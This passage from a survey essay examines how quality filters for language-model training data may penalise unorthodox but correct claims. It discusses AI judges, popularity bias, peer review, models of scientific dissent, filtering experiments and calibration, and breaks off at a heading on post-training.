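A researcher could collect passages written between 1954 and 1984, some arguing that bacteria cause ulcers and others that acid does, and match them for length, format and technical level. Rewriting all of them in one style would make the match closer. The researcher would then score the passages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the DCLM classifier and an AI judge, and count how many on each side pass the thresholds developers use.

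The test also needs unpopular claims that turned out to be wrong, such as the 1989 claim of cold fusion. A filter is detecting error if it marks down cold fusion but not the claim that bacteria cause ulcers, and penalizing dissent if it marks down both by the same amount.

Hindsight is the main difficulty. Any current AI judge was trained on text written after 1984, including the finding that bacteria cause most ulcers, so it might favour a 1970 page making that claim for reasons nobody had in 1970. Models trained only on old text could help. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one and checks such models for leaks of later text with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a model should not be able to recall events after its cutoff date. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, includes Talkie-1930, a model trained on text up to about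 1930. Its training data could include the early attacks on Wegener but not the sea-floor evidence that vindicated him in the 1960s. For ulcers, the cutoff would have to fall between 1954 and the early 1980s. Historical models are also small and might be poor judges of any text.

*Chronologic* also found that models trained mainly on recent text can rate a modern answer as more likely than an authentic one from the period. Old passages may therefore score badly just because they sound old, so the test should compare them only with other old passages.

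A researcher could avoid the hindsight problem by studying disputes that are still open. They could score texts on both sides today, publish the scores and wait for an answer. The wait would be shorter for questions that a large clinical trial or a replication study is about to settle.

### What developers tell AI judges about false claims

FineWeb-Edu's instructions don't include accuracy as a criterion, so its filter may be as insensitive to accuracy as the copy of GPT-3's filter seemed to be. Other developers do include it. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B score documents from zero to five. Their lowest band includes "misinformation or ambiguities" that hinder understanding, alongside spam and casual chatter. They also told the model to lean towards a lower score whenever it was uncertain. This second instruction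 may matter more for heterodox claims, because a model has good reason to be uncertain about a claim that most of its training text contradicts.

This scoring method was one of four that Gowtham and colleagues tried. Models trained on the data it selected averaged 51.28% across the benchmarks. The method the team adopted, which selects pages that resemble benchmark questions, averaged 53.8%. The scoring instructions did not shape the finished corpus, though they show how some developers think about false claims.

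*TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a prompt that gives 40% of the weight to language, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience count as unreliable. If the judge followed the weights exactly, a fluent and detailed page of pseudoscience could lose every mark for safety and reliability and still score four out of five. In practice it might also lose marks for knowledge, since the prompt calls for factual information.

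The method in *TBDFiltering* creates a different risk for heterodox pages. To save computation, it sorts text into clusters of similar passages, has Gemini 2.5 Flash score up to 100 passages from a cluster, and uses the average to decide whether to keep the whole cluster. If the average is inconclusive, it splits the cluster further. Gemini scores less than 10% of the text. A careful 1970 article on bacteria and ulcers that Gemini never scored might be grouped with quack cures and removed, or it might equally be grouped with ordinary articles on the stomach and kept.

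On standard benchmarks, models trained on the filtered text did 1% to 5% better, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text. The gain was about the same when the judge used FineWeb-Edu's prompt, so there was no evidence that asking about reliability helps or hurts benchmark performance, though the two prompts also differ in other ways.

### Famous wrong answers

A language model asked to judge whether something is true can only rely on its own beliefs, and language models seem to favour whatever is well known. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer the same but varied how famous the three wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions, where guessing would score 25%.

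| Model | Wrong options all more famous than the answer | Wrong options chosen at random | Wrong options all less famous than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 29.3% | 31.0% |

The two large models scored about nine percentage points lower when the wrong options were more famous than the right one instead of less famous. The small models' scores barely changed, and Gemma scored slightly higher when the wrong options were more famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

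Some of the paper's more striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In one test, every wrong option was more famous than the correct answer, so almost any error had to count as choosing a more famous option, and 99.8% of five models' errors did. The headline figure, that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, matches the result for one small model.

Favoring a famous answer is also different from favoring an orthodox one. In one question, the answer was Marie de' Medici, but a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois. No historian disputes the answer, so the model was not following a majority view. The result resembles the familiarity bias suspected in AI judges, except that it concerns facts instead of wording. This makes it more plausible that a judge would doubt an obscure claim, but it doesn't measure how the judge would score a page that argues for one.

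### How AI reviewers treat new research

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to filtering, because the reviewer has to judge a text that may contradict earlier work. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences with those of the human reviewers. The humans put more emphasis on the novelty of a study's design and the clarity of its presentation, while GPT-5-mini put more on empirical rigour and technical detail. GPT-5-mini also overrated papers that the humans had rated poorly, even though the researchers had told it to be critical.

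*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 12 models and 898 papers. Most of the models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that scored pages in the Blu-WERP experiment, gave ratings 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4's ratings were about half a point below those of human reviewers at one of the two conferences. Nearly all the models' reviews criticized clarity less than human reviews did, and several models' reviews criticized reproducibility more.

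The clearest figure for this generosity comes from *SoundnessBench* (2026), in which AI judges passed 73.87% of research proposals that conference reviewers had marked as unsound. If AI judges make similar mistakes on web pages, they are more likely to let in bad heterodox work than to keep out good heterodox work. This inference is uncertain because the models seemed to give too much credit for familiar benchmarks and standard comparisons, which research in a new direction often lacks.

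*ReviewGuard* (2026) reports something like the vindication test. It describes an AI reviewer trained to favour papers that later have a large impact, and lists papers that a conference first rejected but other researchers later cited heavily. Human reviewers gave one of them, MMBench, an average score of 5.25, while the AI reviewer gave it 7.70, and the paper later received 1,618 citations. But the examples are hand-picked, the AI reviewer was trained to make this kind of prediction, and a new benchmark for AI models is not really an unorthodox claim.

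An automated score can also look sensible on average but fail to separate true findings from false ones. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) tested a program for checking scientific writing on 20 well-known papers. The program gave 0.281 to the 2023 paper announcing LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor that other laboratories could not reproduce, and 0.278 to a paper from RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments. A 2010 economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, later notorious for a spreadsheet error, scored 0.553, nearly as high as the paper on the first detection of gravitational waves, which scored 0.570. Other programs probably share this weakness, because whether a result is true often depends on facts that are not in the text.

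### Human gatekeepers

AI filters should be compared with the people who already decide which ideas get published and funded. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Journals eventually published 808 of them. The three leading journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 without sending them to reviewers. Their editors and reviewers still did better than chance, since papers they rated more highly tended to collect more citations. However, citations measure a paper's influence, not whether it is correct.

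Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied novelty more directly. They randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers 15 grant proposals from a pool of 150. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical keywords that had not appeared together in earlier publications. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment rules out harsher evaluators as the explanation, but the novel proposals may still have been worse, since nobody carried out all 150 to compare their results.

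Reviewers may also reward conventional framing without saying so. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, collected review scores for 26,731 papers at 46 conferences and had a language model propose explanations for why one paper in a pair had scored higher. The best explanations concerned a paper's storytelling and its connection to existing literature, which reviewers seldom mentioned in their comments. That connection is harder to make in a paper that rejects the existing literature. However, a language model both proposed the explanations and judged how well they fitted, so some of the apparent preference may come from the model rather than the reviewers.

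Human decisions are noisy as well as biased. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) reports that two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS disagreed on 23% of the papers that both considered in 2021. This noise gives unusual papers some protection, because an author rejected by one journal can try another, where different people will read the paper. Most of the rejected medical manuscripts were eventually published this way. But if a widely copied filter rejects a page, it will reject that page everywhere the filter is used.

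Corpus filters also inherit the decisions of human gatekeepers. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that a model trained on published papers starts from the consensus, because journals have already removed most failed experiments and many challenges to accepted theory. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the textbooks ruled out. He faced years of hostility before winning a Nobel Prize in 2011. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result, though they didn't test one. Web corpora cover more than journals do, so they can include dissenters whom editors reject, but only if the filter keeps their pages.

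### What a filter gains and what it loses

The case for filtering is strong even if filters do remove some correct ideas. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 heterodox documents, of which 100 are right. A filter that drops 80% of them regardless of truth removes 7,920 wrong documents and 80 right ones. Let b be the benefit of removing a wrong document and c the cost of removing a right one. The filter does more good than harm if

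7,920 × b > 80 × c, or c < 99 × b

So the developer should regret the filter only if losing a right document is at least 99 times as bad as keeping a wrong one. The table compares this filter with two others, again with invented numbers.

| Filter | Wrong documents removed | Right documents removed | Share of remaining documents that are right | Break-even ratio of c to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 80% of both | 7,920 | 80 | 1.0% | 99 |
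| Drops 90% of wrong, 30% of right | 8,910 | 30 | 6.6% | 297 |
| Drops 80% of wrong, 95% of right | 7,920 | 95 | 0.3% | 83 |

The first filter removes heterodox documents without changing the share that are correct, which is 1% before and after filtering. Only the second keeps correct documents at a higher rate than incorrect ones. The third does worse than chance, which could happen if cranks imitate textbook prose and serious dissenters write in forums.

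The break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of heterodox documents that are right. If that share were 10% instead of 1%, the ratio for the first filter would fall from 99 to 9. The share surely varies by subject and is probably much lower for perpetual-motion machines than for disputed questions in nutrition.

The values of b and c are hard to estimate. A wrong document about medicine could lead a chatbot to give dangerous advice, while a right one could help a researcher find a treatment years earlier, but only if the model learns the idea and someone asks about it. The loss from filtering also depends on how much the documents repeat each other. If all 100 right documents make the same argument, it survives the first filter in 20 copies, but if each makes a different argument, 80 arguments disappear.

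Filtering also does less damage once a correct idea becomes widely accepted. Thousands of conventional sources now state that bacteria cause ulcers, so a developer who drops every pre-1984 page on the subject hardly affects what a model learns about ulcers. The lasting damage is to ideas that are correct but still unpopular, and nobody can count how many of these there are.

### When dissent helps a community find the truth

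The calculation above counts every wrong document as harmful, but John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it. He also argued that a silenced opinion may be true or partly true. Mill was writing about suppressing opinions, and a developer who leaves a page out of the training data doesn't silence its author. But a model that was never trained on the arguments for a false claim may be worse at answering them.

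Philip Kitcher gave a different defence of minority views in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), pointing out that a community can benefit when some members work on a theory they all consider less likely. Suppose ten scientists face two rival theories, with a 60% chance that the first is right and a 30% chance that the second is. Anyone working on the right theory has a 50% chance of proving it. If all ten work on the favourite, the community finds the truth about 60% of the time. If four of them work on the rival instead, the chance rises to 87%, because those four would have added almost nothing to the six already working on the favourite but add a lot to a theory nobody else is testing.

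A scientist who always backs the likelier theory would never join the minority. Kitcher argued that ambition can help, because if colleagues share the credit for a discovery, a less crowded theory may offer each of them a better chance of fame.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman asked how a community can keep such a minority going for long enough. He took the ulcer story as his example and modelled it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Zollman's scientists choose between two methods in the same way. In each round, every scientist uses the method that seems better to them, sees the result, hears the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their estimates by Bayes' rule.

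A small invented example shows how this goes wrong. A scientist starts with two numbers for each method, α and β, which act like remembered successes and failures. After s successes in n new trials, the estimated success rate is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose that antibiotics work 60% of the time and acid treatment 50%. Everyone starts with the correct estimates, 60% for antibiotics (α = 3, β = 2) and 50% for acid treatment (α = 2, β = 2). Someone tries antibiotics on ten patients and only four recover. The estimate for antibiotics falls to 7/15, or 47%, which is below the estimate for acid treatment. A result this bad or worse happens by chance about 17% of the time.

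If every scientist hears about that trial and no other, they all switch to acid treatment. Nobody tries antibiotics again, so no new results correct the estimate. The community can then stay with the worse treatment permanently, even though each scientist has behaved sensibly. If only a few colleagues hear about the trial, the others continue with antibiotics, get better results and eventually bring everyone back. Zollman thinks Palmer's 1954 study was a real case of this, an honest mistake that did damage because it convinced almost everyone.

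Limiting communication between scientists preserves disagreement in the model, and so does giving them initial beliefs strong enough that a single bad result doesn't move them. With both at once, the disagreement never ends and the community fails to settle on the better method. Zollman therefore argued for transient diversity, which lasts long enough to prevent a hasty decision and then gives way to agreement. His argument doesn't support keeping every discredited theory in circulation forever.

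Corpus filters could make a community more like the fully connected one. If most scientists asked models trained on similarly filtered text whether antibiotics were worth trying, they would all get the same discouraging answer. But they can still read journals and run experiments, so the comparison holds only to the extent that they rely on the models.

### Objections and newer models

Limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with small experiments, few scientists and two methods that are nearly equally good. When evidence is plentiful, scientists who communicate freely find the truth just as reliably and faster. Real communities seldom know which situation they are in, so they can't use the model to decide how much to communicate. The broader finding, that inquiry improves when scientists pursue different approaches for a time, has held up across several kinds of model.

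*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a scientific community in which some members use AI. Each research strategy is a list of binary choices, such as which animal to test a drug on. The value of one choice can depend on others, so a community can get stuck on a strategy that no single change improves. Some scientists can ask an AI system about the computational choices. When the system recommended the same best practice to everyone, it helped only if those choices were largely independent of the rest and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise the community converged too early and did worse in the long run.

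Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped under the same narrow conditions, but advice tailored to each scientist's other decisions helped much more widely. This suggests that how people use a model could matter as much as what its corpus contains, although Fazelpour and colleagues did not simulate a corpus.

*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) simulates scientists who copy whatever seems to work. In 2,301 simulations, the scientists collected data, fitted small neural networks to them as theories, and borrowed parts of one another's theories. They could check a theory only against data they had collected, while the researchers could check it against the whole simulated world. The scientists overestimated their theories under every copying rule, and a stronger preference for apparently successful theories made this worse. Communities with that stronger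 preference were good at discarding poor explanations but failed to find better ones. A filter that selects pages for apparent credibility might similarly remove poor explanations without finding better ones.

Keeping a rival theory available can also help people notice that the accepted one has failed. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) start from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument that many of a theory's failures become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible alternative. They simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Some simulated scientists kept track of both theories and how much they believed each. When the evidence changed, these scientists went through a period of uncertainty and then switched to oxygen. Others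 had only a single set of estimates, which they adjusted without changing their explanation. However, the researchers supplied both theories at the start, so the simulation doesn't show how a community would recover a theory it had lost.

Adding dissent to a group of AI models does not guarantee better thinking. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested groups of language models that exchange answers. Results with GPT-4o-mini fitted Zollman's idea that temporary disagreement helps. Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested that dissent helps only when the models revise their underlying judgments as well as the wording of their answers.

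## How does filtering change what a model knows and how sure it is?

A model trained on filtered text usually scores higher on tests than one trained on a random sample of pages. Those scores mostly measure the kind of knowledge that appears in exams, and they are weak evidence of how sure the model is of its answers. Filtering can change that confidence too, because it alters how often each side of a dispute appears in the training text.

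### Higher scores, mostly on exams

Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) measured the gain on German text in *Repetition over Diversity*. They trained three classifiers to score 496 million pages that had already passed basic rules and deduplication. One classifier scored coherence, one scored how rich a page was in facts, and one scored educational quality by criteria like FineWeb-Edu's. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets as needed.

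The table shows accuracy in percent. ARC-Easy and MMLU use exam questions, HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage.

| Training text | Share of pages that pass | Passes over the text | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | | 1 | 41.1 | 27.1 | 37.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
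| Coherent | 61% | 1 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 40.5 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Rich in facts | 8.8% | 1.5 | 46.2 | 28.3 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 6.1% | 3 | 50.9 | 28.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.6 |
| All three | 5.1% | 3.6 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 39.2 |

The strictest set raised the average by 4.9 points. Dropping incoherent pages alone accounted for 2.1 of those points and left 61% of the pages.

On the four of the six tests that use exam-style questions, the model trained on educational pages beat the one trained on coherent pages by an average of 3.7 points. On the other two, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, it did 0.9 points worse on average. Part of a gap that small could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because an educational filter selects the kind of writing that exam questions come from. Wettig and colleagues similarly found that the best mix of topics for MMLU contained far more science than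 the best mix for HellaSwag. A developer who chooses a filter by exam scores will therefore tend to choose one that favours textbook prose.

Aynetdinov and colleagues also read samples of pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored low. Most had real faults, but a fair number contained useful information and simply weren't written as teaching material.

A better filter can keep more text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes small classifiers trained on an AI judge's labels. For Spanish, one setting kept over 9% more tokens than the rules it replaced and produced a better model.

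### What an average score can hide

In an older and larger set of experiments, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the corpus at a time (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Their quality filter was the classifier used for Google's PaLM model, which identifies text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows how filtering C4 changed performance on questions from different fields, as a percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

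| Share of C4 kept | Academic | Biomedical | Web | Books | Average of all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +6.4 | +6.1 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
| 84% | −0.3 | +3.7 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| 73% | +1.0 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| 46% | +0.8 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +0.7 |

The mildest filter worked best on average. Every filter hurt performance on questions about books, even though the classifier rated books highly, and the strictest filter hurt it most. Academic and biomedical text scored low, yet performance on questions in those fields improved the most with the mildest filter. So a page's quality score was a poor predictor of how keeping or dropping similar pages would affect what a model learned.

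Models trained without toxic pages produced less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of C4, also lowered performance on unrelated questions by an average of 2.7%, although some of that loss may come from having less text to train on. Quality filtering made models better at recognizing toxic text but also more likely to produce it.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from The Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 collections. Leaving out books, 7% of the data, lowered the average score by 2.7%. Leaving out academic writing, 13% of the data, raised it by 0.2%. They concluded that a broad mixture of sources usually helped more than text chosen for a particular test. Their filtering thresholds were much looser than those used for FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, so the results may understate the losses from current filters.

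### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which text produces the best model when computation is not the limit. They drew random samples of Common Crawl containing between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, often passing over the same text many times. On the smallest sample they compared the raw crawl with five filtered versions:

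- a filter for English, which kept 28.2% of the tokens
- a rule against repetitive pages, which kept 45.3%
- a rule requiring common English words such as "the" and "of", which kept 50.4%
- the full set of rules used to reproduce the RefinedWeb corpus, which kept 13%
- the DCLM pipeline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier to those rules and kept 2.1%

They judged each model by its average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic textbook-style text. All three are cleaned or synthetic, so the test should have favoured the models trained on filtered data.

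The smallest model never did as well when trained on the raw crawl as when trained on the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw crawl than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the raw crawl had the best result. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

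The DCLM filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so its poor results might have been due to the shortage of text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by using 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left, but the raw crawl and the looser filters still did better.

The researchers also deliberately added junk to the sample. In one test, they mixed in extra web pages after shuffling the words within each page. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the normal pages by several to one. A shuffled sentence about Paris still contains the word "France", so it can teach a model that the two words are related. Pages of random letter strings harmed small models, but harmed larger ones less.

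These results do not mean that developers should stop filtering now. When a model with a billion parameters was trained on a sample of 670 million tokens, the raw crawl beat text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass. This took about three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would do better after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That crawl is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, so the estimate could be far off, and it concerns only the RefinedWeb rules. It is still unknown when raw text would beat text selected by a strict quality classifier.

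The German results seem to contradict this. When Aynetdinov and colleagues moved to models with a billion parameters, the strictest set's lead over random pages grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points. With the smaller models, the strictest set was still ahead after 200 billion tokens. By then, the model trained on it had gone through the same pages seven times, while the model trained on random pages had repeated none.

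But the two studies cover different situations. In the English experiments, a one-billion-parameter model did better on the raw crawl than on filtered text only after about 100 billion tokens of training, with a sample of only 10 billion tokens. The German pool held far more text than the 200 billion tokens the models trained on, so the less filtered text had little chance to catch up. The German pages had also already passed basic filtering rules, so the comparison did not include a raw crawl.

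Strict filtering seems to help when computation is scarce relative to text, and to lose its advantage as computation grows. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to use small high-quality datasets to train filters rather than models, because such datasets lack diversity. The case for discarding unusual pages therefore rests largely on limited computation, and it should be weakest for the developers with the most computing power.

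### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

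where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still know little. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the average annual chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

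Confidence is harder to measure when a model answers in sentences, because it can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They tested models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models (models with no post-training) were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made little difference.

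Their explanation is that pretraining removes easy mistakes. If a model assigned a 70% probability to "Paris"-type answers where they were correct only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its prediction error. Training should lead to that adjustment, provided the model can predict what kind of answer it will give.

But in pretraining, a "correct" prediction is one that matches the text. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability each appear about that often in natural text. Suppose that in 1970, 90% of the pages on stomach ulcers gave acid as the cause and 10% gave bacteria. A model that gave the two answers in those proportions would be perfectly calibrated to the text, regardless of what causes ulcers.

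The model would be calibrated to the truth as well only if 90% majorities were right about 90% of the time across many such disputes. The two kinds of calibration probably coincide on trivia and school mathematics, because most of what people write about these subjects is correct, but they can differ widely in a scientific controversy.

### How a filter changes a view's share

A filter changes how often each claim appears in the text, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the change. Let p be the share of pages on some question that take a particular view. A filter keeps a fraction k₁ of those pages and a fraction k₂ of the others. The view's new share is

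p′ = p × k₁ / (p × k₁ + (1 − p) × k₂)

Dividing the top and bottom by k₂, and writing r for the relative retention rate k₁/k₂, gives

p′ = p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

If 10% of pages take a particular view and the filter keeps them at 0.4 times the rate of other pages (r = 0.4), the view's share falls to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. A filter that keeps half of all pages and one that keeps a fiftieth have the same effect on this share if r is the same, though in practice a strict threshold usually makes r smaller. Repeating pages also changes r. If the filter keeps both views at the same rate but the developer then includes the other side's pages twice, r is 0.5.

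| Share before filtering | r = 0.8 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 34.8% | 21.1% | 6.3% |

Whether the change does harm depends on how often the minority is right. If 10% of pages dissent on each of many questions, a model whose confidence matches the share of text gives the majority answer with 90% confidence before filtering and 95.7% after filtering with r = 0.4.

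| How often the minority is right | Error before filtering | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points underconfident | 2.3 points underconfident |
| 7% | 3 points underconfident | 2.7 points overconfident |
| 10% | none | 5.7 points overconfident |
| 20% | 10 points overconfident | 15.7 points overconfident |

The filter improves calibration if dissenters are right less than about 7% of the time. People who claim that vaccines contain microchips are surely right less often than that. On an open question in nutrition, a 10% minority may well be right more often, and the filtered model would then be too sure of the majority view. Filtering can also cause errors other than overconfidence. If a filter favours the wrong side of a dispute, r for the correct view is below one even when most pages support that view.

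Mohri and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from a simplified model in which an answer's probability is its share of similar training examples. In that model, filtering helps only if the filter passes wrong answers at a lower rate than right ones. To check how often the crawl contradicts accepted facts, they had GPT-5-mini classify pages that shared keywords with exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The averages were 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and zero for world religions.

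Even in the raw crawl, therefore, at least 92% of the pages that took a side on these subjects were right. That leaves little for a filter to correct, which helps explain why large models could do without one. Exam questions deal with settled knowledge, though, so these figures don't cover disputes in which a filter could shift the balance much further.

The formula describes the corpus exactly but only approximates a real model, which does more than count pages. The model might learn to discount claims that appear mostly on unreliable sites, or infer an answer from other facts. No study appears to have tested how closely a model's confidence on disputed questions follows the balance of its training text.

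### Facts that appear only once

Many facts are undisputed but rare, such as the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must make mistakes about such facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

The proof rests on an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. In the same way, if 20% of the facts in a corpus appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. But it has no way to tell a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In outline,

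rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, and it assumes that no unseen statement is more plausible than another. A model could still avoid such errors by admitting ignorance, but it would not be calibrated to its training text. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is very large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

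Filtering makes rare facts rarer and can remove them entirely. Suppose five pages mention a fact and a filter keeps 10% of pages, each independently. The fact has a 59% chance of disappearing from the corpus and a 33% chance of surviving on exactly one page. A random sample of the same size would lose just as many facts, so a developer with a limited budget can't avoid this loss. But if all five pages are written in an unconventional style, and the filter keeps only 4% of such pages, the chance of losing the fact rises to 82%. A fact on 100 such pages would still have a 98% chance of surviving. Conventionality bias should therefore do the most damage to knowledge that few people have written down.

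A filter could also make a model look more accurate under the theorem than it is. If the filter removed every obituary, the remaining corpus would contain fewer facts that appear only once, and a model trained on it would produce fewer false birthdays when generating text freely. But users could still ask the model for the birthdays that the filter had removed.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training simple word-pair models on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from zero to 100%, the share of false statements rose from almost zero to about 50%. Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on synthetic biographies. For one model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions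 held steady, but the model became too sure of the repeated examples, which made its calibration worse.

Corpus developers also repeat favoured pages, such as those in the top tier of Dolma 3. The effect may not carry over, because late repetition increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced false statements by 8% to 10%.

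Rare examples can also help a model discover things that were not in its training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on thousands of known materials, varying the share whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. They then tested whether the models could propose materials that had entered a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models found more of these materials when the training set contained more one-off combinations, even when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed. In a related test on materials from the same period as the training data, wrong proposals increased along with right ones. Removing rare examples to prevent false statements might therefore also prevent some discoveries.

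Repeating the data weakened this benefit. After three or five passes over the final training set, calibration error grew with the share of one-off examples, and extra one-off examples no longer led to more discoveries. Additional passes helped when one-off examples were few but hurt when they were common. This is a reason to be cautious about repeating a small filtered corpus, as the German study did. That study counted correct answers but did not measure confidence or discovery. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues studied fine-tuning on narrow tasks, and the effect may be weaker in pretraining.

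A model might be easier to calibrate on a corpus with fewer rare items. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. As models grew, the mismatch shrank more slowly on kinds of text with more rare content. If the rare content is the reason, filtering could improve a model's calibration on conventional text while leaving it less prepared for everything else.

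### The effect of post-training

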